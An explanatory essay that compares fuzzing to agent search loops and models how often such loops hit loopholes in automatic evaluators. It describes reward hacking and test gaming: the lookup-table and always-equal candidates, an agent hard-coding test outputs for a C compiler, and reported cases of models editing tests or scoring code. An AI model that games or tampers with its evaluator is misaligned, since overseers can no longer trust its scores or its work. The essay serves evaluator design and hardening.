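# What fuzzing research predicts about cheap agent search finding evaluator loopholes

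## Fuzzers, agent search loops and evaluator loopholes

A fuzzer is a program that tests another program by generating many inputs, running the program on each and recording the ones that make it crash. Fuzzing dates back to the 1980s. Software companies now routinely fuzz browsers, operating-system kernels and common libraries, because a crash on a malformed input often indicates a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

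An agent search loop uses the same sort of repetition to produce solutions. An agent here is a language model that can write files and run code. It proposes a candidate solution, an automatic evaluator scores it, and the loop uses the score to decide what to keep or try next. The evaluator may be a test suite, a timer, a scoring script or a second model. Proposing and scoring one candidate is one trial. Engineers use these loops to write software and tune machine-learning models, and mathematicians have used them to look for unusually good geometric and combinatorial constructions.

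A fuzzer finds crashes that no programmer foresaw, without insight, by trying a great many inputs. An evaluator is also a program that somebody wrote in limited time, and a search loop tries many candidates against it. If some candidates can score well without doing the task, the loop should find them much as a fuzzer finds crashes. How far this prediction holds matters in practice because the evaluator is often the only check left. In *SpecBench*, a study of coding agents, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe that agents now produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight comes down to the automatic tests.

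### How a fuzzer works

Suppose the program under test opens image files. The fuzzer takes a valid image, flips a few bits at random and runs the program on the damaged file. The program almost always shows a corrupted image or rejects the file with an error message, both of which are harmless. Very rarely, a flipped bit changes the width recorded in the file, the program writes past the end of its reserved memory, and the operating system kills it. The fuzzer saves the file that caused the crash and goes on to the next.

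*The Fuzzing Hype-Train*, an overview of the field, calls the saved crashing input a witness because any developer can run the program on it and reproduce the failure. Each crash a fuzzer reports is therefore real. A run without crashes proves much less, since the next input might have caused one.

Fuzzers are designed to run as many inputs per second as possible. Generating an input must take almost no time, and engineers work to shorten each run, for instance by copying a program that has already started up instead of starting it afresh. The overview recommends that any comparison between fuzzers run for at least 24 hours, which allows about 86 million inputs at one millisecond per run.

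A blackbox fuzzer doesn't use the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones. A greybox fuzzer adds lightweight markers to the program that record which parts of the code each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code and makes later inputs by mutating the kept ones. Suppose a program crashes only when its input is the four characters "bug!", and it compares the characters one at a time. A blackbox fuzzer that draws four random bytes has a one in 256⁴ chance of causing the crash on each try, or about one in 4.3 billion. When a greybox fuzzer tries an input that starts with "b", the program reaches the comparison with "u", which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input. If it always mutates its most advanced input and changes one random byte at a time, each further character takes about 1,024 tries (four positions times 256 values), and the crash takes about four thousand.

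### The test oracle

A test's oracle is the part that decides whether the program behaved correctly. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, divides every test into an input, the program under test, the output and the oracle, using a function that recognises leap years as an example. The function returns "false" for the year 1900. To judge that answer, the tester needs the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, and that rule has to come from outside the program.

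Fuzzers can find faults without knowing a program's correct output. Hardly any program should crash, whatever its purpose, so a crash is usable evidence of a fault. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) calls this kind of check an implicit oracle, a term from a survey by Barr and colleagues for an oracle that looks for general anomalies, such as abnormal termination. The paper also describes how easily an implicit oracle can be mistaken for one that checks the answer. In one set of tests for a checker that should refuse forged bundles of evidence, every run that ended in an error code was counted as a correct refusal. A checker that stopped for an unrelated reason would have been counted the same way.

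The crash oracle is also narrow because, according to *The Fuzzing Hype-Train*, only a small subset of security violations crash the program. A write that spills into neighbouring memory may show up much later or never. Fuzzing teams therefore compile programs with sanitizers, extra checks that turn a silent violation into a crash. AddressSanitizer, the most common, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones. These checks strengthen the oracle but slow down every run, so the fuzzer gets fewer tries in the same time.

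### Forms of the agent search loop

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of such a loop as finding, in a set *S* of possible solutions, the solution *s* with the highest score *h*(*s*), where *h* is the evaluator that assigns the scores. The user's wishes enter this formula only through *h*.

In the simplest version, independent sampling, the agent attempts the task *n* times from the same starting point and the loop returns the attempt with the best score. In linear refinement, the agent repeatedly tries to improve its latest candidate, and the loop returns the last version even if an earlier one scored higher.

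With a small change, linear refinement keeps the best candidate so far. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March, is a minimal example. An agent edits the file that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, measures how well it predicts a validation text, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night. The evaluation code is in a separate file that Karpathy marks as not to be modified.

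Tree search lets the loop return to earlier candidates and branch from them. AIDE, Jiang and colleagues' system for machine-learning engineering, stores every candidate in a tree and chooses each step by a fixed rule. It first drafts solutions from scratch until it has enough. Then it debugs a broken candidate if one lies within a set depth, and otherwise makes a single change to improve a working candidate, usually the best one. After *N* rounds it returns the highest-scoring candidate it has recorded.

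Evolutionary search works on a population of programs. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, the user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. In each cycle, the system samples a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database, puts them into a prompt, has a language model propose an edit, scores the edited program and stores it with its score (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Thousands of model outputs are enough for AlphaEvolve, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions.

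Those counts can be misleading. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what they call search mode, in which the language model writes a program that has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can. One slow call to the model may therefore start a search through millions of constructions. Such a run has far fewer trials than a fuzzing campaign, but the number of objects the scoring formula evaluates may be comparable.

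Independent sampling corresponds to blackbox fuzzing, since no attempt draws on another. Every other form of agent search uses earlier results to guide later attempts, as a greybox fuzzer does. But a greybox fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, while a search loop mostly keeps candidates that score higher, so it drifts toward whatever the evaluator rewards.

### What a loophole is

A loophole is a flaw in an evaluator that lets a candidate score well without doing what the task's author intended. When the evaluator only accepts or rejects, a false pass is a candidate that it accepts but the author would not accept after examining it fully. One loophole can admit any number of false passes. Rejecting good work is also an evaluator error, and it wastes effort, but it is not a loophole.

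A toy example shows how such flaws arise. The task is to write a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns it in ascending order, with every number still present. The evaluator calls the function on five lists (`[]`, `[7]`, `[2, 1]`, `[3, 1, 2]` and `[5, 4, 9, 1]`), compares each result with the expected list, and gives one point per match. Three bad candidates each earn all five points.

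The lookup candidate contains the five test lists with their answers and returns any other list unchanged. The set candidate converts the list into a set, a Python collection that drops repeated values, and sorts what remains. Instead of a list, the always-equal candidate returns an object with its own definition of equality, which Python permits. Under that definition the object equals everything, so it passes the evaluator's check that the result equals the expected list.

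| Candidate | Five visible tests | Extra test `[8, 6, 7]` | Extra test `[2, 1, 2]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sort | 5 of 5 | accepted | accepted |
| Lookup | 5 of 5 | rejected | rejected |
| Set | 5 of 5 | accepted | rejected |
| Always-equal | 5 of 5 | accepted | accepted |

The two extra tests distinguish three kinds of loophole, each closed by a different change. The lookup candidate fits only the visible tests, so almost any new list exposes it. The set candidate exploits a blind spot, since none of the five tests contains a repeated number. Only a list with repeats will catch it, however many other lists are added. The always-equal candidate interferes with the scoring, so no list will catch it unless the evaluator changes how it compares results, for example by first checking that the result is a plain list. Held-out tests, which the search never gets to use, therefore usually catch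 fitted candidates, but they catch candidates that exploit a blind spot only if they cover the missing cases, and they can't catch interference if they run through the same scoring code.

All three kinds occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues asked an agent for a C compiler, and it built a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their stored outputs, which is a larger version of the lookup candidate.

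Mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve had trouble with blind spots in their scoring programs. Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at equal distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance. Terence Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, recounts that the first scoring program accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, and that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in virtually the same place. This made the distances agree, but the polygon was not a valid counterexample. Georgiev and colleagues describe a repaired score that rescales the polygon to a standard width and divides each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding the points together makes the result worse. With that score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every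 vertex has three others at equal distance, but none in which every vertex has four.

The problem of finding the largest sofa that fits round a corner needed similar care. A program that checks the sofa's position only at chosen moments can miss the sofa cutting through a wall between those moments. Tao and colleagues therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout.

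Agents have been found to interfere with scoring mainly when they have broad access to the machine that runs the evaluator. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed such cases in November 2025. The review included a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that some models had modified the tests or scoring code during evaluations, often successfully.

### Hard cases and the dispute over "reward hacking"

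A hurried programmer could write the set candidate in good faith, and the same is true of much larger failures. Zhao and colleagues also had agents build a database engine for SQL, the standard language for querying tables. Agents often wrote separate pieces of code to join tables, group rows and filter the groups, and each piece passed the visible tests for its own feature. A query that used all three at once failed because the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had produced. One such engine passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. The specification had stated that users would combine the features, so the engine is a false pass, and the evaluator has a blind spot because it does not test those combinations.

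The engine may also be an instance of reward hacking, depending on the definition. The term means raising the measured score without achieving, or while harming, the intended goal, and authors differ on whether it requires intent. Zhao and colleagues come close to holding both views. They define a "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests, and the database engine contributes 65 percentage points to it. But they also write of the engine that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

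NIST gives the best reason for a broad usage, although its term is "cheating". It defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was out of bounds. If a model can score well by an unintended route, the score no longer measures what the evaluation was meant to measure, whatever the model understood. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate, important question.

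One counterargument is that calling this hacking can lead engineers to the wrong remedies. An engineer who hears that an agent has hacked its tests will restrict the agent's access, look for signs of deception or change the training. None of that helps if the agent merely left out something that no test checked for, or could not build it. A gap between two sets of tests may arise even without pressure from the visible score, because combinations of features are harder to implement than single features. Zhao and colleagues anticipate this objection and correctly note that a program which truly met the specification would pass both sets. But this shows only that the program is defective, not that pursuing the score made it so. On several of their tasks, the gap hardly moved when they added combination tests to the visible suite, which they take as a sign that the combinations were difficult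 to implement.

The broad notion is more useful for the comparison with fuzzing, and "loophole" expresses it without implying wrongdoing. A fuzzer finds bugs without intending to. Whether a search finds a flaw depends on how often its candidates trigger it, by accident or otherwise. Intent matters again when predicting how that frequency will change with a stronger agent, since mistakes from lack of skill should become rarer but deliberate exploits may not.

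Whether a candidate is a false pass can also depend on who the author is. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix bugs from real software projects. NIST reports that agents searched a project's version history and found information there about the later state of the code. A patch copied from that history may be entirely correct. It would satisfy a user who wants the bug fixed, but a researcher who wants to measure debugging skill would learn nothing from it, so the patch is a false pass only if the researcher is the author. Similarly, in the sorting task, an author who wanted a list without repeats would accept the set candidate. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that each program has a single true oracle, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, and for practical purposes leaves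 the decision to whoever wrote the code change.

### The analogy part by part

With these terms the correspondence between fuzzing and agent search is easy to set out.

| Fuzzing | Agent search loop |
|---|---|
| Input | Candidate |
| Program under test | Evaluator |
| Bug in the program | Loophole in the evaluator |
| Crash that the bug causes | False pass through the loophole |
| Inputs kept for reaching new code | Candidates kept for their scores |
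| Crash detector, with any sanitizers | Held-out tests or human review, where they exist |

People often treat crashes as the equivalent of loopholes, which is good enough for most purposes. When counting, however, a loophole corresponds to a bug, because many crashing inputs can come from one bug. *The Fuzzing Hype-Train* describes grouping crashes into distinct bugs as a hard task in its own right. Similarly, a hundred lookup tables with different contents all exploit the same weakness in the sorting tests. Statisticians of fuzzing call the distinct things to be discovered "species", and here the species are loopholes.

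Fuzzers and agent search loops also generate candidates differently. Random bit flips mostly produce useless inputs, whereas a language model produces code that usually runs and that takes account of the task, the earlier attempts and sometimes the tests themselves. Georgiev and colleagues stress that AlphaEvolve's mutations are "not random character flips". This could make a loophole far easier to hit than blind mutation would, if the model can read the evaluator and work out its weak point, or harder to hit, if the model's training disposes it to attempt the task honestly. Fuzzing research provides no figure for either effect.

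Two further differences are more fundamental. First, a crash is plainly a failure, while a false pass looks like success. In ordinary testing the evaluator is the oracle, but in this analogy it is the program under test (second row of the table), and no other oracle checks it. When the always-equal candidate receives five points out of five, the log contains the same entry that a correct sort would have left. The false pass is a witness in the fuzzer's sense, since anyone can run it again, but nobody has a reason to, and even a careful reader of the logs may miss it. Second, loopholes are harder to count for the same reason. The mathematics that relates discoveries to the number of trials applies to loopholes as it does to bugs, but a fuzzing team sees its discoveries and the operator of a search loop usually does not.

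The other difference is that a fuzzer reports what it finds, while a search loop submits it as the answer. A developer uses the fuzzer's crashing file to repair the program. AIDE returns the candidate with the highest score, so if that candidate is a false pass, the user receives it. One crash among ten thousand harmless inputs is a good result for a fuzzer. A search loop fails if it finds one false pass with a perfect score, even alongside ten thousand mediocre but legitimate candidates, because it discards all the others.

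### The premises of the argument

The argument that cheap agent search reliably finds loopholes because fuzzers reliably find crashes depends on four premises, any of which can be false even if the other three are true.

1. Loopholes exist. The evaluator accepts some candidates that the author would reject. Five tests of a sorting function leave plenty of room for this, and an evaluator that checked a formal proof of correctness would leave much less.
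2. Many trials reach them. Each loophole has a per-trial probability, the chance that a single trial hits it, and the loop runs enough trials to make a hit likely. Where that probability is zero, for instance because the agent has no means of touching the scoring code, no budget is large enough.
3. Selection keeps them. A false pass must score at least as well as the honest candidates beside it. On the sorting task an honest solution also earns five points, so the loop has no reason to prefer the lookup table; on a task that the agent cannot solve honestly, the false pass wins outright.
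4. Low cost favours them. For the same money, many trials by a cheap agent must end in a false pass more often than a few trials by a capable one. Fuzzing lends this some support, since fuzzers owe much of their success to cheap runs, but a fuzzer never has the option of doing the task properly, and a capable agent may do so at the first attempt.

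## How discoveries grow with the number of trials

A search loop can exploit a loophole only if one of its trials hits it, so the second premise depends on how many trials that takes. Fuzzing researchers have studied the same question about bugs, and they have a short formula for the expected number of discoveries and data from hundreds of programs to compare it with.

### The species model

Ecologists surveying rainforest insects catch and identify a limited number of animals, then have to reason about the species they did not catch. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied ecologists' statistics to software testing. Each generated input corresponds to one caught animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the code or the bug it triggers. The relative abundance of a species is the probability that a newly generated input belongs to it.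 For a loophole, this is the per-trial probability of finding it.

Suppose that loophole *i* has per-trial probability *p*ᵢ, that these probabilities stay fixed, and that the trials are independent. One trial misses the loophole with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. All of *n* trials miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, so at least one of them hits it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all the loopholes gives the expected number of distinct loopholes that *n* trials hit:

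*S*(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

The sum is correct even if one candidate can use two loopholes at once, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

The chance of finding a particular loophole at first grows almost in proportion to the number of trials. If each trial has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, 100 trials have about a 1 per cent chance and 200 trials about a 2 per cent chance. The chance reaches 63 per cent at 10,000 trials and 95 per cent at about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed for a 95 per cent chance is three divided by the per-trial probability.

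*S*(*n*) counts distinct loopholes, so finding the same one again does not increase it. In fuzzing, most hits are repeats. Zhao and Liu (2016), in *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, collected 4,000 crashes that came from 363 different bugs, about eleven per bug.

Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) derives the same curve for bugs and lists the conditions under which it holds. The product must not change during the run, the fuzzer must keep roughly the same configuration, and the definition of a distinct bug must stay the same. No more than about one input in ten may trigger any given bug. Earlier results must have little or no influence on what the fuzzer finds next. An agent search loop can break all of these conditions, and it breaks the last one by design whenever it builds on earlier candidates.

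### Böhme and Falk's three laws

The shape of the curve depends on how widely the probabilities differ, so the formula alone does not determine it. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, therefore measured the curve on almost 300 open-source programs. Of these, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, and 25 from a Google test suite in which every program has a known vulnerability. The other six came from a range of fields and included the network analyser Wireshark. They used two greybox fuzzers: LibFuzzer, which tests units of a program, in six-hour runs, and AFL, which tests whole programs, in 96-hour runs. With repetitions, this took over four years of processor time. They counted vulnerabilities, runs that crashed, and several measures of code coverage as species.

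Böhme and Falk simulated larger numbers of machines rather than running the fuzzers on them. A "machine" in the paper stands for a rate of generating inputs, so to simulate eight machines they divided every elapsed time recorded in an ordinary run by eight. A crash that one machine found after 40 minutes counts as a crash that eight machines would find after five. This assumes that coordinating the machines adds no overhead and that every useful input reaches all of them at once.

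Böhme and Falk derived three empirical laws from these data. The first is that each doubling of the machines adds about the same number of new species, or fewer, in a fixed time. Finding one more bug in that time therefore requires a multiple of the machines needed for the previous bug. They tested this law by fitting a straight line to the number of extra finds against the logarithm of the number of machines. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, the line accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variation in crashing runs and over 99 per cent of the variation in coverage. For vulnerabilities in the Google test suite, it accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variation in one-minute campaigns and 97.3 per cent in eight-minute campaigns.

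According to the second law, if one machine can already find something, doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find it. LibFuzzer took five hours and 55 minutes to make 166 runs crash on one machine, and would take less than a minute on 512 simulated machines. The third law gives the chance of one particular find. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines, this chance follows an S-curve. It stays close to zero, climbs steeply around the point where a find becomes likely, and levels off near one. The number of machines at which the steep climb occurs varies widely between vulnerabilities. On a single machine, LibFuzzer triggered the known vulnerability in the c-ares library within 20 seconds in all twenty runs, but it never triggered the ones in harfbuzz and lcms.

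The second law has no empirical content of its own, because dividing every recorded time in a log by 512 makes every find come 512 times sooner, whatever the log contains. It holds for real machines only to the extent that they can share their work without overhead.

The law about new finds describes a measured slowdown in finds over the course of a run, but the evidence for it is uneven. The OSS-Fuzz comparison covers only three doublings, from 45 minutes to six hours, and many gently bending curves look straight over such a short range. The one-minute campaigns on the test suite cover eight doublings. AFL's results were less regular. The number of inputs it kept for reaching new code grew by a constant amount per doubling on three of the six programs and by less on the others, and on Wireshark eight machines covered as much code as 64. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the library libxml2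 for 90 days, coverage rose unexpectedly partway through, so the curve has two straight stretches.

LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run contributes at most one find. The straight lines for crashes and vulnerabilities therefore show how first finds accumulate across many programs. Only the coverage data show how discoveries accumulate within one program, which is what matters for a single evaluator. Böhme and Falk also left out OSS-Fuzz programs that crashed within the first few minutes, so the quickest first finds are missing from their curves.

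### Why each doubling adds the same amount

In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software research for practitioners, Marcel Böhme explains the law about new finds by adding up S-curves. On a logarithmic axis, each bug's curve is almost a step, because the fuzzer almost never finds the bug before that point and almost always finds it after. Ten of these curves add up to a wobbly staircase, and a large number add up to something close to a straight line.

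A search typically finds a species with probability *p* after about 1/*p* trials. After *n* trials, it has therefore found nearly all species with probabilities well above 1/*n* and hardly any with probabilities well below it. Doubling the number of trials halves this boundary, and the new finds are roughly the species with probabilities between 1/(2*n*) and 1/*n*. If every such band holds the same number of species, every doubling brings the same number of new finds.

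Böhme and Falk simulated this case. For each species, they drew a number *X* uniformly between 0 and 32 and set its chance of discovery on one machine to 2 to the power −*X*. With a thousand species, about 31 fall into each unit of *X*, and the total discovered grows almost in a straight line. With a single species, it follows the S-curve.

They call this spread of probabilities a power law and say their law about new finds depends on it. The law fails if there is only one species or if all species are equally likely. They infer the spread from the straight lines in their data and describe the simulation as an explanation, not a proof. For an evaluator's loopholes, the spread is therefore an assumption that has to be checked. It is plausible because some mistakes come naturally to any programmer and others take an odd idea.

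The curve changes shape if the bands contain different numbers of vulnerabilities. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), a set of mathematical models of technological progress, models the rate at which researchers find vulnerabilities as falling as a power of time. The exponent, α, reflects how much harder each vulnerability is to find than the one before. When α is 1, the total grows by a constant amount per doubling, as in Böhme and Falk's law. The total grows faster if α is below 1, because rare vulnerabilities outnumber common ones, and levels off if α is above 1, because rare ones are scarcer.

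### A worked example with five loopholes

Suppose an evaluator has five loopholes with per-trial probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. In the sorting task, the set candidate might use a common loophole and the always-equal candidate a rare one. The table gives the chance of hitting each loophole at least once. The last column, *S*(*n*), is the sum of each row.

| Trials | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | Expected finds |
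|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.74 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.74 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 3.73 |

Running ten times as many trials adds one expected loophole, and doubling the number adds 0.3. The first 100 trials yield 0.74 expected loopholes, while the 90,000 trials between the last two rows add only one.

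For someone who relies on the evaluator, whether the search finds any loophole matters more than how many it finds. A single trial has a probability of about 0.989 of missing all five, so the chance that at least one trial has hit a loophole reaches 95 per cent after about 270 trials. Nearly all of that chance comes from the most common loophole, which would take about 300 trials to reach 95 per cent on its own.

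If the evaluator's author closes the most common loophole, finding any one of the remaining four takes about 2,700 trials at the same level of confidence. If the author always closes the most common remaining loophole, the number of trials needed for each subsequent hit is as follows.

| Loopholes closed | Trials for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | almost 100% |
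| 1 | 2,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 27,000 | 11% |
| 3 | 270,000 | 1% |
| 4 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% |

### Two opposite predictions

The same mathematics implies that even a modest search should find a loophole early in an evaluator that nobody has patched. An evaluator that has been through several rounds of patching should be much harder to exploit, because each round multiplies the number of trials needed to find the next loophole. Any question about whether agent search "finds loopholes" therefore has to specify how much the evaluator has been patched.

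Karpathy's autoresearch loop, at about a hundred experiments a night, would probably find a loophole in the unpatched evaluator within three nights. It would need 27 nights if one loophole were closed, and about nine months if two were. A run of several thousand trials, which is AlphaEvolve's scale, would find a loophole after the first patch but probably not after the second.

In 2008 Jason Shirk, Lars Opstad and Dave Weinstein presented fuzzing results for more than 250 Windows Vista file parsers. According to Microsoft Research's summary, half a million inputs were enough to produce a crash in most of the parsers that crashed at all. But when the team ran one fuzzer for 27 million inputs, it was still finding new bugs. *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019) also found that most bugs appeared shortly after a fuzzer started on a new piece of code. It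 adds that easy bugs tend to hide others, because LibFuzzer stops when it finds a bug.

The first loopholes in an evaluator take fewer trials to find than later ones, so an organisation that runs short searches against many fresh evaluators should expect to find more loopholes in total than one that uses the same number of trials in a single long search. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) recommends fuzzing many programs briefly rather than one program for a long time if the aim is to find bugs quickly. In the five-loophole example, 1,000 trials on one evaluator find an expected 1.74 loopholes, while 1,000 trials divided among ten separate evaluators of the same kind find an expected 7.4.

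The formula also gives the number of new loopholes to expect from repeating a search after patching. Suppose 1,000 trials run against the five-loophole evaluator and the author closes every loophole they hit. The first run hits 1.74 loopholes on average, and a second, independent run of 1,000 trials hits 0.33 new ones. The second number is *S*(2,000) − *S*(1,000), the gain from doubling the number of trials, because the second run adds only loopholes that the first run missed.

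Böhme and Falk open their paper with a similar case, in which Google fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines, a hundred times its usual number, and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. They put the chance that an attacker with five million machines then finds another at about 15 per cent or less. That looks too low by their own law. If a hundredfold increase in machines brings five bugs, each doubling brings about 0.75 of a bug on average, so the attacker's chance is much higher than 15 per cent. Patching increases the computing power needed to find the next bug, but an opponent with somewhat more computing power can often still find it.

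Both predictions depend on how much the probabilities differ between loopholes. Suppose all five loopholes had a per-trial probability of 10⁻⁴. The expected number of finds would be 0.05 after 100 trials, 0.48 after 1,000, 3.16 after 10,000 and 5.00 after 100,000. Small searches would usually find nothing, but the expected finds would then rise to nearly all five loopholes within a narrow range of numbers of trials. Closing one loophole would raise the number of trials needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one only from 6,000 to 7,500.

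A long tail of rare loopholes is worse for the author. Suppose one loophole has a probability of 10⁻² per trial, ten have 10⁻³ each, a hundred have 10⁻⁴ each, and so on down to ten thousand at 10⁻⁶ each. Each trial is equally likely to hit any of these groups, so closing the most common loophole raises the required number of trials only from about 60 to about 75. Patching single loopholes barely helps, and the author has to remove whole groups at once, for example by changing how the evaluator compares results instead of adding one more test.

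Search finds a loophole early only if at least one is common. If the most common loophole has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit on each trial, the first hit takes about three million trials, whether or not anyone has patched the evaluator. Fuzzing data make it plausible that code nobody has fuzzed contains common flaws, but they do not give the probabilities for any particular evaluator.

### Other tests of the growth curve

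In *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012), which predates Böhme and Falk's work, Furia, Meyer and colleagues looked for a law of this kind within single pieces of software. They tested 42 classes, or modules, from libraries in the programming language Eiffel. The code contains contracts, which are conditions that must hold before and after each operation, and these served as the oracle. A typical session ran about two million test cases, and the tool kept going after it found a fault, so the data show how faults accumulate after the first. The team compared nine kinds of curve, and a polynomial in the logarithm of the number of tests fit best for about two thirds of the classes. This curve's growth slows much as Böhme and Falk's does, but it has four adjustable numbers, so it fits data more easily than a straight line does.

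Furia and colleagues also showed that growth of this type follows if each fault is ten times less likely than the one before, as in the five-loophole example. But in their experiments on 38 Java classes, most curves levelled off, as they would if the testing tool had found nearly all the faults it could reach. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the software, the tool or the lack of contracts in the Java code. The curve for an evaluator with few loopholes might also level off, at the number of loopholes an agent can reach.

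In the largest field study, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The fuzzer found a bug in 36 per cent of projects in the first session after they joined, and in 20 per cent in the second. The share first fell below 5 per cent in session 26 and afterwards stayed around a median of 2.19 per cent, even after thousands of sessions.

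The early sessions fit a constant gain per doubling well, but the later ones do not. Under that law, a session's yield should fall roughly in inverse proportion to its number, so 36 per cent in session 1 implies 18 per cent in session 2, 1.4 per cent in session 26 and less than 0.04 per cent after a thousand sessions. The last two figures are far below what Shirai and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because they counted projects with at least one bug rather than the bugs themselves, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

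The most likely explanation is that the programs kept changing. Shirai and colleagues cite a study that traced 77 per cent of fuzzing bugs to recent code changes. In their own data, coverage fell in 28 per cent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 18 per cent of those that did not, and they attribute such falls to large additions of new code. New code introduces new common bugs, which take few trials to find. Evaluators also change when their authors add tests, port the scoring script to a new task or upgrade a library. The tenfold increases in the patching table apply only if the evaluator does not otherwise change. If an author closes one common loophole but introduces another, the number of trials needed returns to 270.

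Shirai and colleagues also report that median coverage rose linearly with the number of sessions, not logarithmically. This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because within individual projects the correlation between sessions and coverage ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, with a median of almost exactly zero. The rise in the pooled figures may partly reflect which projects had been in the service longest.

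### Correlated trials and changing probabilities

The formula treats trials as independent draws, but trials by one model tend to resemble one another because the same training and prompt lead to the same ideas. A loop that refines its latest candidate also stays close to that candidate.

Suppose an agent exploits a loophole in every tenth trial of one run out of ten, and never in the other nine runs, so that the average probability per trial is one in a hundred. If the trials were independent, the chance of hitting the loophole at least once would be 63 per cent after 100 trials and almost 100 per cent after 1,000. In a single run, the chance is 10 per cent after 100 trials and still 10 per cent after 1,000. Ten fresh runs of 100 trials each raise it to 65 per cent. For a given average probability, correlation between trials therefore makes a long run less dangerous than the formula for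 independent trials suggests, but restarting with a different prompt or model brings back much of the danger.

The second part of Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that the probability of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the product. After a team has run a sophisticated fuzzer on millions of inputs and stopped finding bugs, a newcomer with five lines of Python can still find many new ones. The article concludes that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. It also warns that a flat curve is weak evidence that few bugs remain, because the run may be too short to reveal a large group of much rarer bugs.

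If the probabilities depend on the searcher as well as the target, they change whenever the searcher does. Several practitioners raised this with Böhme and Falk, who quote them in the paper. Cornelius Aschermann objected that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. For instance, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of its input format reaches more code with a fraction of the computing. Böhme and Falk agree that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the remedy is a smarter fuzzer, not more machines. Their law describes what happens when the same fuzzer gets more tries.

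In the program that crashes on "bug!", keeping partial matches cut the number of trials needed to find the bug by a factor of about a million. An agent that reads the evaluator's code may need fewer trials by a similar factor. In the five-loophole example, suppose the author has closed the most common loophole, so that a hit takes about 2,700 trials. If a new model is ten times as likely to hit each of the remaining four, a hit takes only about 270 trials, which cancels the effect of the patch. A new model that is less likely to tamper with scoring code would need more trials to hit loopholes that require tampering. Trial counts from two searches are therefore comparable only if both use the same agent, prompt and tools.

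*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* similarly models vulnerability research and finds that a more creative searcher, whose rate of discovery falls more slowly, ends up with more vulnerabilities than a faster but less creative one. The model suggests that the more creative searcher would keep finding vulnerabilities for many years. This is worse for an evaluator's author, since each patch leaves less time before the searcher finds another loophole.

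### Sharing discoveries among parallel searches

Böhme and Falk tested their assumption of free sharing in a preliminary experiment with up to 32 fuzzers running at once. The fuzzers were blackbox in one setting and greybox in the other two. In one greybox setting, each fuzzer kept its own collection of useful inputs. In the other, the fuzzers shared one collection, so an input that reached new code for one was immediately available to the rest. Sharing greatly increased the number of branches covered. Without it, 32 greybox fuzzers gained little more from running in parallel than 32 blackbox fuzzers did, because each had to repeat the early steps for itself and few got beyond them.

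Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, found that sharing can work even better than Böhme and Falk assumed. They built a parallel version of AFL with a central scheduler and compared it on 12 programs with single-core AFL, which ran longer so that both used the same amount of computing. On average, the parallel version covered 1.09 times as many paths with four units of computing and 1.28 times as many with 128. They suggest that this might be evidence against the law about new finds.

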